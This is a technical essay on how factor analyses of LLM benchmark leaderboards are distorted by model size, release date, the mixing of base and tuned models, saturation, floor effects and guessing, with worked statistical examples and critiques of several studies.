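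The rank correlation between subtasks averaged 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two subtasks that involve looking up attributes in a list of objects, and the lowest was 0.11, between a subtask on the plausibility of sentences about sport and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

For each subtask, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve, starting at chance level, that predicts the score from the logarithm of the parameter count. The curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance. Kearns subtracted each model's predicted score from its actual score and correlated these differences between subtasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negative.

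A simple formula helps to interpret this fall. Suppose size explains a share s of the variance in every subtask. Removing its effect subtracts s from every covariance and from every variance, so a correlation of r becomes

adjusted correlation = (r − s) / (1 − s)

A fall in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 corresponds to an s of about 0.31, which is well within the range of Kearns's curves. For the average correlation to fall to zero, size would have to explain 64% of the variance in every subtask, but it explains less than that in all of them.

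The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total of 19. These values probably come from a different matrix than the average correlations, because a first eigenvalue can't be smaller than 1 plus 18 times the average correlation, which would be 12.5 before the adjustment and 9.6 after it. Kearns may have used ordinary correlations for the eigenvalues. Either way, much of the general factor remains after the adjustment.

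Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model scale. The main evidence is a factor analysis without size as a variable, in which the largest factor accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, which Kearns points out is close to the best result for any single subtask. But that leaves 53% unexplained, and the dominant factor also split up when Kearns transformed the scores without adding size to the model. Calling the factor a proxy for scale is therefore too strong, although size clearly makes it larger.

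Other studies found weaker or less consistent links with model size. According to Kearns, size explained 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, and the largest of the three factors in Burnell and colleagues' study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, only one of the eight factors correlated noticeably with size (0.72), and that correlation came mainly from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed.

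### Release date and the rise and fall of G

Krakauer studied release date instead. The 39 models in the table, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro, came out between February 2019 and December 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond (a selection of the hardest GPQA questions) and HumanEval (a programming test). For these 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

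To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed the residuals. The lines rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, and they explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores. The first component accounted for 77% of the variance in the residuals, down from 90% in the original scores. The average correlation among the five benchmarks was 0.71 after the adjustment, compared with about 0.87 before (calculated from the 90%). The formula for the adjusted correlation gives an s of about 0.57, which is within the range of variance explained by the lines. Release date therefore accounts for part of the general factor in this table, but a large factor remains.

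Krakauer also divided the models into four periods by the main development methods of the time, and ran a separate PCA on each period, using four benchmarks and leaving out GPQA. The last column of the table below comes from the paper's appendix, where Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to remove any relation between benchmarks. In 5% of the shuffles, the first component explained more of the variance than the percentage shown.

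| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Shuffled scores, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | no test |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | no test |

The paper's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to this pattern. The rise from 79% to 92% means little because the first period has only three models. Standardised scores on a benchmark add up to zero, so with three models the third score follows from the other two. The correlation matrix then has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so the first component must account for at least half the variance. If the three models had unrelated random scores, the first component would account for about 72% on average, not much less than Krakauer's 79%.

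### Four explanations for the fall to 64%

**Specialisation.** Krakauer's own explanation is that laboratories took the same approach until early 2024, training ever larger models on more data, and then specialised. Some built models that reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on code or tool use. A second component appears in the last period, and Krakauer describes it as separating deep search (MATH and GPQA) from broad recall (the other benchmarks). But the four-benchmark analysis does not include GPQA, so that part of the description must come from elsewhere.

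A narrower spread could explain the fall in the average correlation over the last three periods, from 0.90 to 0.73 to 0.43, if the standard deviation of the common quantity roughly halved each time. Solving the first formula in this section for v gives v = r/(1 − r), so these correlations correspond to a v of 9, 2.7 and 0.75, and to standard deviations of 3, 1.6 and 0.9. Such a narrowing is plausible given the models' scores on Krakauer's scale of general performance, which runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest. The second period includes both Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58, while in the last period o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 are both at 100.

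Models released within months of each other can still differ widely in ability. GPT-4, for example, came out four months before the much weaker Llama 2 70B Chat. Krakauer overlooks this in arguing that time can't explain a fall between periods because the models within a period came out only months apart.

Correlations alone cannot distinguish a narrower spread from specialisation by laboratories, but covariances might. A narrower spread alone would reduce the common variance and leave the variance specific to each benchmark unchanged, whereas specialisation would increase the specific variance.

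When a benchmark is saturated, most models score near the top, so small chance differences decide their order and the benchmark's correlations with others fall. Krakauer regards a benchmark as saturated when the best models exceed 90%, and estimates that the best MMLU scores are levelling off at 94%. Saturation would also reduce the variance specific to a benchmark, so it could partly hide the evidence of specialisation in the covariances.

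With four models, there are at most three nonzero eigenvalues, and the first component of unrelated scores explains about 60% of the variance on average, compared with the observed 64%. Even with seven models, the first component of Krakauer's shuffled scores reached 64% one time in twenty. The appendix states that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the last period and that the two-factor structure for that period is only a description.

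The second eigenvalue does not help much either. Krakauer gives it as 1.24 in the first period and 1.88 in the last, both above the common threshold of 1 for keeping a factor. The first figure is impossible, because the first factor's 79% share of a total of 4 is 3.16, which leaves only 0.84. The paper's formula standardises the scores with a divisor of n and then divides by n − 1, which inflates eigenvalues by a factor of n/(n − 1). The corrected values are about 0.83 and 1.41. In the last period, the three nonzero eigenvalues add up to 4 and so average 1.33, which makes a second eigenvalue of 1.41 unremarkable.

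Chance alone could therefore explain the 64%, though the other three explanations remain possible. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models but is still uncertain. A single correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models has an interval of −0.05 to 0.96. There is much better support for a large first component in the two middle periods. That component exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffled scores in both periods, which Krakauer considers the strongest evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of time.

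### Should researchers remove the effect of size?

Kearns treats size as a nuisance, because researchers learn nothing new about abilities from a factor that only recovers a known design parameter. Psychologists similarly compare each child with others of the same age, because ten-year-olds outperform five-year-olds on every test, which would make the tests correlate even if the underlying skills were unrelated.

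Ilić and Gignac regard size as a possible cause of general ability. They predicted that larger models would score higher on the general factor, because more parameters allow a model to capture more complex patterns. They compare this to the link between intelligence and the density of neurons in the brain. In their data, larger models did score higher, with diminishing returns. They also cite an experiment in which Google trained its PaLM 2 model at four sizes, from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters, and performance on 27 benchmarks improved with size, though not always linearly. On this view, controlling for size would remove real differences in general ability.

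Suppose a general ability has a variance of 4, of which model size causes 3, and each benchmark has an independent variance of 1. The correlations between benchmarks are then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Removing the effect of size lowers them to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even though the general ability is real. If there is instead no general ability and size raises each skill separately, a size effect with a variance of 4 and the same independent variance also produces correlations of 0.8, but they fall to zero after the adjustment.

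Adjusting for parameter count can give evidence for a general factor more easily than against one. Correlations that survive the adjustment must have some source other than parameter count, but those that disappear could have come from either a general ability that depends entirely on size or separate skills that all improve with size. Kearns acknowledges that the data are observational and can't establish causation.

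Whether to remove the effect of size also depends on the question. Size helps to predict scores, so it should stay in an analysis meant to predict how a new model will do on an untested benchmark. It should be removed when the question is whether models of the same size differ in a general way, as Kearns's average correlation of 0.48 suggests they do.

### What parameter count leaves out

Parameter count is a poor measure of the resources behind a model. Size explained 47% of Kearns's largest factor. If a single factor produced all the correlations of 0.64, size would explain 0.47 × 0.64, or 30%, of the variance in each subtask, and the adjusted correlation would be 0.48, which is what Kearns found. Adjusting for parameter count cannot show whether the remaining 53% of the factor reflects better data and training, which vary across the leaderboard just as size does, or a general ability that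 does not depend on resources.

The amount of training data is the most obvious omission. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, included it in a study of 285 models from 170 families on the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They modelled four skills, each tied to one benchmark, and let each skill depend on model size, the number of training tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) and an effect shared by each family. They placed a base model and its tuned version in separate families.

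| Skill | Effect of log size | Effect of log training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Mathematics scores depend more on the amount of training data, while common sense and BBH scores depend more on model size. Kearns's adjustment used only BBH, and the same adjustment would probably remove less from a leaderboard full of mathematics tests. The family effects, which exclude size and the amount of data, still correlated at more than 0.5 between BBH and mathematics, between BBH and common sense, and between common sense and instruction following. Model families that are better than expected at one skill tend to be better than expected at others. This pattern supports a general factor beyond scale, although data quality and training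 methods could also produce it.

Models of equal size can score very differently. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of operating particle physics software, Qwen3 14B scored 0.815 and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.336. Size and score had a correlation of 0.82 across the nine open models in *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial exams. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by further training Kimi K3, scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also beat three different trillion-parameter models, though it has about half as many parameters.

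Adding variables besides model size does not always help explain performance. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used size, training tokens and instruction tuning to predict how well 41 open models could reason about other people's mistaken beliefs. Together the three variables explained 44% of the variance. Only size had a statistically significant effect, with accuracy rising about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, was less than half the size of OLMo 2 32B.

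For mixture-of-experts models, it is unclear which measure of size to use. These models have many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so their total size can be many times larger than their active size, the number of parameters in use at any moment. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), the logarithm of size explained 79% of the variance in factual recall among 16 ordinary models. It explained 71% among 28 models when the sample also included mixture-of-experts models, plotted by their total size. Total size is a sensible choice for stored facts, but active size may matter more for other tasks. A researcher who adjusts for size on a leaderboard with both kinds of model has to choose one of these measures for every benchmark.

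Many commercial developers do not publish model sizes. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, so an adjustment for size would have excluded two thirds of them. Estimating the missing sizes is risky. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, size correlated at 0.56 with the average score across 17 models, three of them commercial models with estimated sizes. Among the 14 models with published sizes, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

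## Mixing base models with instruction-tuned and chat models

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers train it further on instructions with good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, to produce a tuned model. Leaderboards usually list both kinds, and the difference in their scores varies by benchmark.

### What tuning changes in a score

Tuning can change a model's abilities, but a score also depends on whether the model answers in a form the scoring software accepts. As the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains, base models can't handle a bare question, so testers put worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both know the answers to the same 60% of the questions on a test. If the base model writes its answers in the right form 70% of the time and the tuned model does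 so 95% of the time, they score 42% and 57%, a 15-point gap with no difference in what they know.

Refusals have the opposite effect. If the tuned model also declines to answer a tenth of the questions, its score falls to about 51%. On a safety benchmark, refusals may count as correct answers.

Tuned models are also trained on text in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A leaderboard that omits the template gives tuned models input unlike their training data, and one that applies it to every model gives base models markers they may not have been trained on.

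How much each effect matters depends on the scoring. A badly formatted answer or a refusal can lower a model's score on MATH and IFEval, which require it to write out its answer, but not on BBH, where the leaderboard's software only compares the probabilities of the listed options.

Tuning also has real effects on performance. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) varied the strength of instruction tuning from none (the base model) to full. On benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, every model did best at partial strength, beating both its base and fully tuned versions by a few percentage points.

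The variance shares from Hardy and colleagues suggest that a model's deployment type affects which benchmarks it does relatively well or badly on more than it affects its overall level. Deployment type alone accounts for 1.9% of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the benchmark accounts for another 4.9%.

### How the gap creates or hides a factor

In a simple example, two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5 within both the base models and the tuned models. Half of the models are tuned, and they score 2 points higher on average on both benchmarks. The two-group formula gives a pooled covariance of 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1.5 and a pooled variance of 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 for each benchmark, so the pooled correlation is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

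If the tuned models score 2 points higher on one benchmark and 1 point lower on the other, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0. The benchmarks are then uncorrelated in the pooled sample, although they are correlated within each group.

With four benchmarks, the same gap can change the number of factors. Suppose all four correlate at 0.5 within each group, which gives eigenvalues of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in either group. Tuned models score 2 points higher than base models on two benchmarks that reward following instructions, and 1 point lower on two older tests with worked examples. In the pooled sample, the correlation is 0.75 between the instruction benchmarks, 0.6 between the older tests, and 0 between any instruction benchmark and any older test. The eigenvalues are 1.75, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.25. A researcher would report two unrelated factors of nearly equal size, although separate analyses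 of base and tuned models would each give one general factor.

If only a tenth of the models are tuned, the correlation in the two-benchmark example with opposite gaps is 0.26 instead of 0.

### The latent regression by type of model

Hardy and colleagues estimated the gaps directly. They used a bifactor model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a language model's general ability, its ability specific to the benchmark, and the question's difficulty. In the same analysis, they predicted all seven abilities from the logarithm of model size and seven yes-or-no labels taken from the leaderboard, while allowing for differences between contributors. They repeated the analysis on random subsets of questions and gave the more precise estimates more weight.

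The table shows some of the results, with the reliability of each estimate in parentheses.

| Predictor | General factor | IFEval factor | MuSR factor | MATH factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increase in size | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.08 (0.39) | 0.04 (0.07) | 0.13 (0.18) |
| Chat template or instruction tuning | −0.22 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) | −1.03 (0.47) | 0.29 (0.86) |
| Chat model | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | 0.52 (0.36) | −0.92 (0.79) |
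| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | 0.70 (0.80) | −0.61 (0.87) |

The estimates are in units of ability, and by the usual convention one unit is about one standard deviation among otherwise similar models. If a model would otherwise answer a question correctly half the time, and the question depends on the specific factor with a weight of 1, an increase of 1.82 on the IFEval factor raises the chance of a correct answer to 86%, while a decrease of 1.03 on the MuSR factor lowers it to 26%. The change is smaller for questions that depend less on the factor.

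Reliability here is the square of the estimate divided by the sum of that square and the estimate's variance across repetitions. It measures how stable the estimate is, not the share of variance explained. The general factor's slope on size has a reliability of 0.97, which means that the estimate of 1.05 typically varies by only about 0.18. The IFEval estimate of 1.82 is just as stable. But the MuSR estimate of −1.03 varies by about 1.1, so if the variation is roughly normal, about one repetition in six would give a positive effect.

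Each estimate compares models that have a label with models of the same size that lack it but have the same other labels. Base models are not the reference category, because "pretrained only" has its own row. The labels can also overlap, since a chat model may or may not have been run with a chat template.

The difference between a chat model that uses a template and a base model is the sum of the two relevant rows minus the "pretrained only" row. The chat model is 1.84 higher on the IFEval factor, 1.21 lower on the MuSR factor and 0.08 lower on the general factor. Without the template, it is only 0.02 higher on the IFEval factor and 0.18 lower on the MuSR factor. Nearly all of the difference between the two types is therefore associated with the template label.

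### Does tuning harm reasoning?

Hardy and colleagues suggest there may be an "alignment tax", meaning that the methods that make models better at following instructions might slightly impair the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires. They caution that their estimates are not causal and that the quality of the leaderboard's labels is unknown.

The test procedure is one alternative explanation. The template label partly reflects how the leaderboard ran the model, and wrapping a long MuSR story in chat markers could change the probabilities of the answer options without changing the model's ability to reason. Submitters also chose which models to tune and which to run with a template, so the two groups may differ in training data or quality.

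The MuSR factor is also hard to measure. On held-out data, its scores had a reliability of 0.29, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.85 for the general factor. The paper's text describes a small negative relation between size and the MuSR factor, but its table of estimates gives +0.04 with a reliability of 0.07.

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version is more informative. Cai and colleagues did this for the Yi-1.5 models and the chat models made from them. The chat models were clearly better at following instructions, perhaps slightly better at mathematics, and little different in common sense and BBH. Cai and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Maia Polo and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models were worse at reasoning. The Yi comparison holds the pretrained weights fixed, but it covers only one family and does not treat MuSR as a separate skill.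 Together with the results on tuning strength, it suggests that tuning may modestly lower scores on some tests but probably does not reduce reasoning ability in general.

Even if tuning has no effect on reasoning, the gap can still distort the factors. Hardy and colleagues found that their factor models overestimated associations most between IFEval and MuSR questions. They suggest that training practices may push the two in opposite directions, and the two-group formula gives the same pattern. If half the models are chat models with a template, and the two specific factors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 within each type, gaps of 1.84 and −1.21 produce a correlation of −0.35 between the factors. A standard bifactor model assumes this correlation is zero.

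### A safety dimension that might reflect tuning

The problem may be greater for safety benchmarks, because developers train tuned models, but not base models, to refuse harmful requests. In September 2026, the American research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method that estimates models' abilities from their answers to individual questions. Ai2 applied it to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, of which six test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite.

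The method found two main dimensions without any information about which benchmark was meant to measure which ability. Ai2 interprets them as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks followed their intended dimension, but there were exceptions:

- BBQ, a test of social bias, followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. Its questions require a model to keep track of people and evidence.
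- WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and counts a refusal or a failure to provide it as the desired response. Models with stronger general reasoning scored lower.
- In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts followed safety, while the harmless prompts, which test for excessive refusals, followed general reasoning.
- In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, the copyright questions followed safety much less than the others.

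Mixing base and tuned models could produce such a dimension. Suppose 20 of 100 models were base models, and the tuned models scored 3 points higher on average on each of two refusal tests. Suppose also that within each type of model, the two tests were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1. Across all 100 models, the covariance would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 9 = 1.44 and each variance would be 2.44, giving a correlation of 0.59. Every test with a similar gap would load on the same factor.

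Ai2's announcement does not state how many of the 100 models are base models, so it is unclear whether the safety dimension reflects mixing base models with instruction-tuned and chat models.

Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two dimensions each time, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the fitting procedure. But repeating the analysis on the same models would also reproduce any dimension caused by a gap between base and tuned models. Fitting the method to tuned models alone would be a better test. If the safety dimension remained, mixing base and tuned models could not be its only source.

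Other work suggests that safety scores contain more than one dimension. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for 134 models. They found three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm) rather than a single safety ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also rejected a single factor within HarmBench alone. A simple gap between models that refuse and models that don't probably does not explain all the variation in these results, because it would tend to put refusal tests on one dimension.

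### Separate analyses, separate families or a variable for type

The simplest remedy is to analyse base and tuned models separately. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* (2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They ran PCA on 12 capability benchmarks, once with 27 base models and once with 26 chat models. The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. Because a large general factor appears within each type, mixing the types can't have created it in these data. Differences in size and date within each group could still enlarge it.

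Ren and colleagues reported the chat results by default and found that most conclusions did not change markedly with base models. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, had a somewhat higher rank correlation with the capability component among chat models (0.79) than among base models (0.64). The main drawback of separate analyses is that each includes few models. The approximate 95% confidence intervals here are 0.57 to 0.90 for chat models and 0.35 to 0.82 for base models, so the difference could be chance.

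Pooling the base and chat models would have given a larger sample but possibly a misleading correlation. If the chat models scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on MT-Bench but no higher on capability, the pooled correlation between the two measures would be about 0.57, lower than in either group.

Cai and colleagues kept all the models in one analysis but treated each tuned version as a separate family, because the effects of tuning vary unpredictably between families. Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct, for example, have separate starting levels on each skill. The analysis can therefore represent tuning that helps one family and harms another, which a single average effect could not.

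The approach assumes that different families are independent, although a base model and its tuned version share most of their training, so the estimates may look more precise than they are. It also moves the mixing to the family level, because the correlations between family effects still combine base and tuned families. If tuning usually raises instruction following and little else, as it did for Yi-1.5, this mixing would weaken the correlations between instruction following and other skills, so it would not explain the correlation of more than 0.5 that Cai and colleagues found between instruction following and common sense.

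Another remedy is to include the type of model as a variable, as Hardy and colleagues did. A simple way to do this with benchmark scores is to subtract the average for base models from each base model's score and the average for tuned models from each tuned model's score. In the example with four benchmarks, this restores every correlation to 0.5 and leaves one general factor. This method uses the whole sample and also estimates the gap between base and tuned models.

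Correlations between benchmarks can differ between base and tuned models, and subtracting each group's average score does not remove that difference. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 among base models and 0.2 among tuned models, with equal variances and equal group sizes, the adjusted correlation is 0.35, which describes neither group. Tuned models may also gain more or less from extra size or data than base models. Cai and colleagues gave both types the same slopes and left separate slopes to future work.

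A more flexible factor model could let each question behave differently in each group, and researchers can formally test whether the loadings are equal across groups. But this requires many language models of each type. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. It used simpler checks because it had not shown that separate estimates for such small groups of related models would be adequate.

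### The case for pooling

People often use a leaderboard to choose among all the models on it, so for them the scores should reflect the difference between base and tuned models. If tuned models follow instructions much better but do slightly worse on tests with worked examples, a factor that separates the two types is useful, and removing it would hide one of the largest practical differences between the models. A pooled analysis may also predict a new model's scores better when that model could be of either type.

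However, many users consider only one type for a given purpose. Someone building a chat service needs a tuned model, while someone planning to do the tuning may want a base model. The pooled correlations also depend on the mix of base and tuned models that people submitted, which may differ from the mix that users consider.

Pooling base and tuned models is reasonable for describing a particular leaderboard if the researcher reports how many models of each type it contains. Correlations within each type are better evidence of how abilities are related within language models, because a factor that appears only in the pooled sample may reflect only the average difference between base and tuned models.

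## Saturated benchmarks, floor effects and guessing

A benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely falls far below the level of guessing. Ordinary factor analysis does not account for these limits because it models each score as a linear function of the factors. This assumes that a given gain in ability adds as many points to a weak model's score as to a strong model's. When the true relationship is curved, the analysis can produce extra factors that only separate easy tests from hard ones.

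### The guessing-adjusted curve

Kearns takes the curve from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that predicts answers to individual questions:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which the score lies halfway between guessing and 100%, and a sets how steeply the curve rises there. The guessing level c is 1 divided by the number of answer options. The formula gives the probability of a correct answer to one question. If all the questions on a test are equally difficult, it also gives the expected score on the whole test. Kearns assumes that the questions within each subtask of BBH are equally difficult.

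On a four-option test with a = 2, a model scores 26% if its ability is two units below the difficulty, 34% at one unit below, 62.5% at the difficulty, 91% at one unit above and 99% at two units above. A one-unit gain in ability therefore adds almost 29 points in the middle of the curve but only about 8 near either end.

Tests that differ only in difficulty can then appear to measure different abilities. The table gives the scores of five models on two tests of the same ability. Both tests have a = 2 and no guessing, but their difficulties are −2 and 2.

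| Ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard test | 0% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% |

The easy test mostly separates the weakest model from the rest, and the hard test mostly separates the strongest. Their correlation is only 0.45, although a single ability determines every score. With two such easy tests and two such hard ones, the eigenvalues are 2.9, 1.1, 0 and 0. The second exceeds 1, the common threshold for keeping a factor, and its factor loads 0.53 on the easy tests and −0.53 on the hard ones. A researcher could easily mistake this factor for a separate ability, such as "advanced reasoning".

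*The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests*, a paper from the 1940s, showed mathematically that factoring the covariances of tests of unequal difficulty tends to introduce a spurious factor that depends mainly on the differences in difficulty. Transforming the covariances removes this factor.

Rank correlations also reduce the problem, because they depend only on the order of the models, which is the same on both tests in the table apart from ties. This may be one reason Zhu's first factor accounted for so much more of the shared variance with rank correlations than with ordinary ones.

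The average correlation among eight benchmarks in Krakauer's table was 0.82. The lowest was 0.42, between WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and MATH, a set of competition problems. These two tests differ in content as well as difficulty, so a curved relationship between their scores is only one possible explanation for the low correlation.

### Benchmarks without spread

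If every model has the same score on a benchmark, that benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks is undefined, because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. In practice the scores still differ slightly by chance, so the correlation shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the models' true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance error has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so true differences make up 90% of the variance in scores. If newer models average 95% with a standard deviation of 1 point, chance error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and true differences make up only 30% of the variance. Chance error multiplies the benchmark's correlations with other measures by the square root of this share. A correlation that would be 0.9 without chance error becomes 0.86 in the first sample and 0.49 in the second.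 A factor analysis of the second sample would give the benchmark a low loading, as if it measured something else.

Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, and suggested that coding ability and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. Saturation is at least as plausible an explanation. MMLU-Pro did not exist when the early models came out, so the comparison mostly covers recent models, many of which score near the top on HumanEval.

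A floor has the same effect. Hugging Face reported in 2024 that most models were close to random performance on GPQA and that few did better than random on MuSR. If all the models in a sample are guessing, differences in their scores are due to chance and will not correlate with anything. This may partly explain why the MuSR factor scores of Hardy and colleagues had a reliability of only 0.29.

The first version of the leaderboard had floors too, since the median GSM8K score in Ilić and Gignac's sample was 8.6%.

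Hugging Face adjusts for guessing on the second version, but this does not restore the missing spread. According to *Scores Normalization*, the software subtracts the guessing level from the raw score and divides by the distance from that level to 100%. A raw score of 60% on GPQA, which has four options, becomes (60 − 25)/75 = 46.7%. This makes averages across benchmarks fairer, but it doesn't change the correlations between benchmarks because it is linear, except that the software sets every score below the guessing level to zero. Among models that only guess, about half get zero and the rest get small positive scores by luck.

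The assumed guessing level can be wrong. ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that the leaderboard assumed ten options for every MMLU-Pro question, but about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. The true guessing level must therefore be between 10.2% and 14%, not 10%.

### Why two questions may correlate at only 0.11

The problem is most severe when each column of the score matrix is a single question. Suppose 90% of models pass one question, 10% pass another, and both depend on one ability. The correlation is highest when every model that passes the hard question also passes the easy one, so 10% pass both. The covariance is then 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.01, and each question has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the correlation is only 0.01/0.09 = 0.11.

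If p is the pass rate of the easier question and q that of the harder one, the general limit is

maximum correlation = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

Two questions with pass rates of 60% and 40% can correlate at 0.67 at most, while two with the same pass rate can correlate at 1. Suppose a single ability determines which models pass each of four questions, and 90% of models pass two of them while 10% pass the other two. The correlations are then 1 within each pair and 0.11 between pairs. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.22, 1.78, 0 and 0, so the single ability appears as two factors of similar size.

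Psychologists encountered this problem in 1941. J. P. Guilford had factored a test of pitch discrimination and found factors related to question difficulty, which might have meant that people use different abilities for coarse and fine differences in pitch. Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, explained statistically that the more two questions or tests differ in difficulty, the lower their maximum correlation, and that these differences appear as additional factors. Ferguson suggested using tests of roughly equal difficulty. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, finds this explanation of Guilford's three pitch factors more convincing than Guilford's own.

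Later work extended the point from difficulty to the whole distribution of scores. In the subtitle of their 1989 article on the factor analysis of questions, Bernstein and Teng warn of "spurious evidence for multidimensionality due to item categorization". The psychologist O'Connor, who lists the article in a guide to parallel analysis, adds that comparing the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data does not solve the problem. Shuffling preserves each question's distribution but destroys its relation to the others, so factors that reflect similar distributions can still pass the test.

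Some researchers did not find difficulty factors in practice. *Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (McDonald, 1967) describes two studies from 1958 that compared ordinary correlations between questions with supposedly better coefficients. One found the same number of factors either way, and the other was presented as a disproof of Ferguson's theory. McDonald replies that Ferguson's argument assumed a nearly perfect order, in which anyone who passes a question also passes all the easier ones, and that the data in these studies may have been nothing like that. He sees difficulty factors as a sign of curved relations between scores and a single factor.

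This reply suggests that leaderboards are more at risk than human tests. The limit on a correlation matters most when the underlying relation is strong, and benchmark scores correlate more strongly across language models than mental tests do across people.

### Tetrachoric correlations and item response models

Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, blamed Ferguson's extra factors on the choice of correlation coefficient. According to McDonald, they recommended the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each question has an underlying continuous, normally distributed quantity, and that a test-taker passes if this quantity exceeds a threshold. The researcher estimates the correlation between the two hidden quantities from the numbers of test-takers who pass both questions, one or neither. In the example with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the tetrachoric correlation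 is 1, and the second factor disappears.

The estimate is unreliable when pass rates are extreme. If the hidden quantities correlated at only 0.5, about 0.07% of models would pass the hard question and fail the easy one. About half of all samples of 1,000 independent models would contain no such model, and in those samples the estimate would be 1.

Guessing is a more serious problem. Suppose 90% of all models know the answer to the easy question, and 10% of all models know the answers to both the easy question and the hard one. Each question has four options, and models guess when they don't know the answer. Then 92.5% pass the easy question, 32.5% pass the hard one and 30.6% pass both. Guessing lowers the ordinary correlation from 0.11 to 0.05 and the tetrachoric correlation from 1 to a little over 0.1. Multiple-choice benchmarks with many weak models are therefore poorly suited to this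 method.

The separate estimates may also be inconsistent with one another. McDonald notes that a matrix of such coefficients can have negative eigenvalues, although eigenvalues are supposed to be variances, which cannot be negative.

Item response models avoid these problems by fitting a curve to each question. The simplest, the Rasch model, assumes a single ability, no guessing and the same slope for every question. Bond recommends it because it puts easy and hard questions on one scale. But because it allows only one ability, it cannot by itself show that one is enough. De Bruin's *Problems with the factor analysis of items* recommends item response theory more broadly for relations that are not linear. Hardy and colleagues used an item response model with several abilities, so the limit of 0.11 does not apply to their bifactor model.

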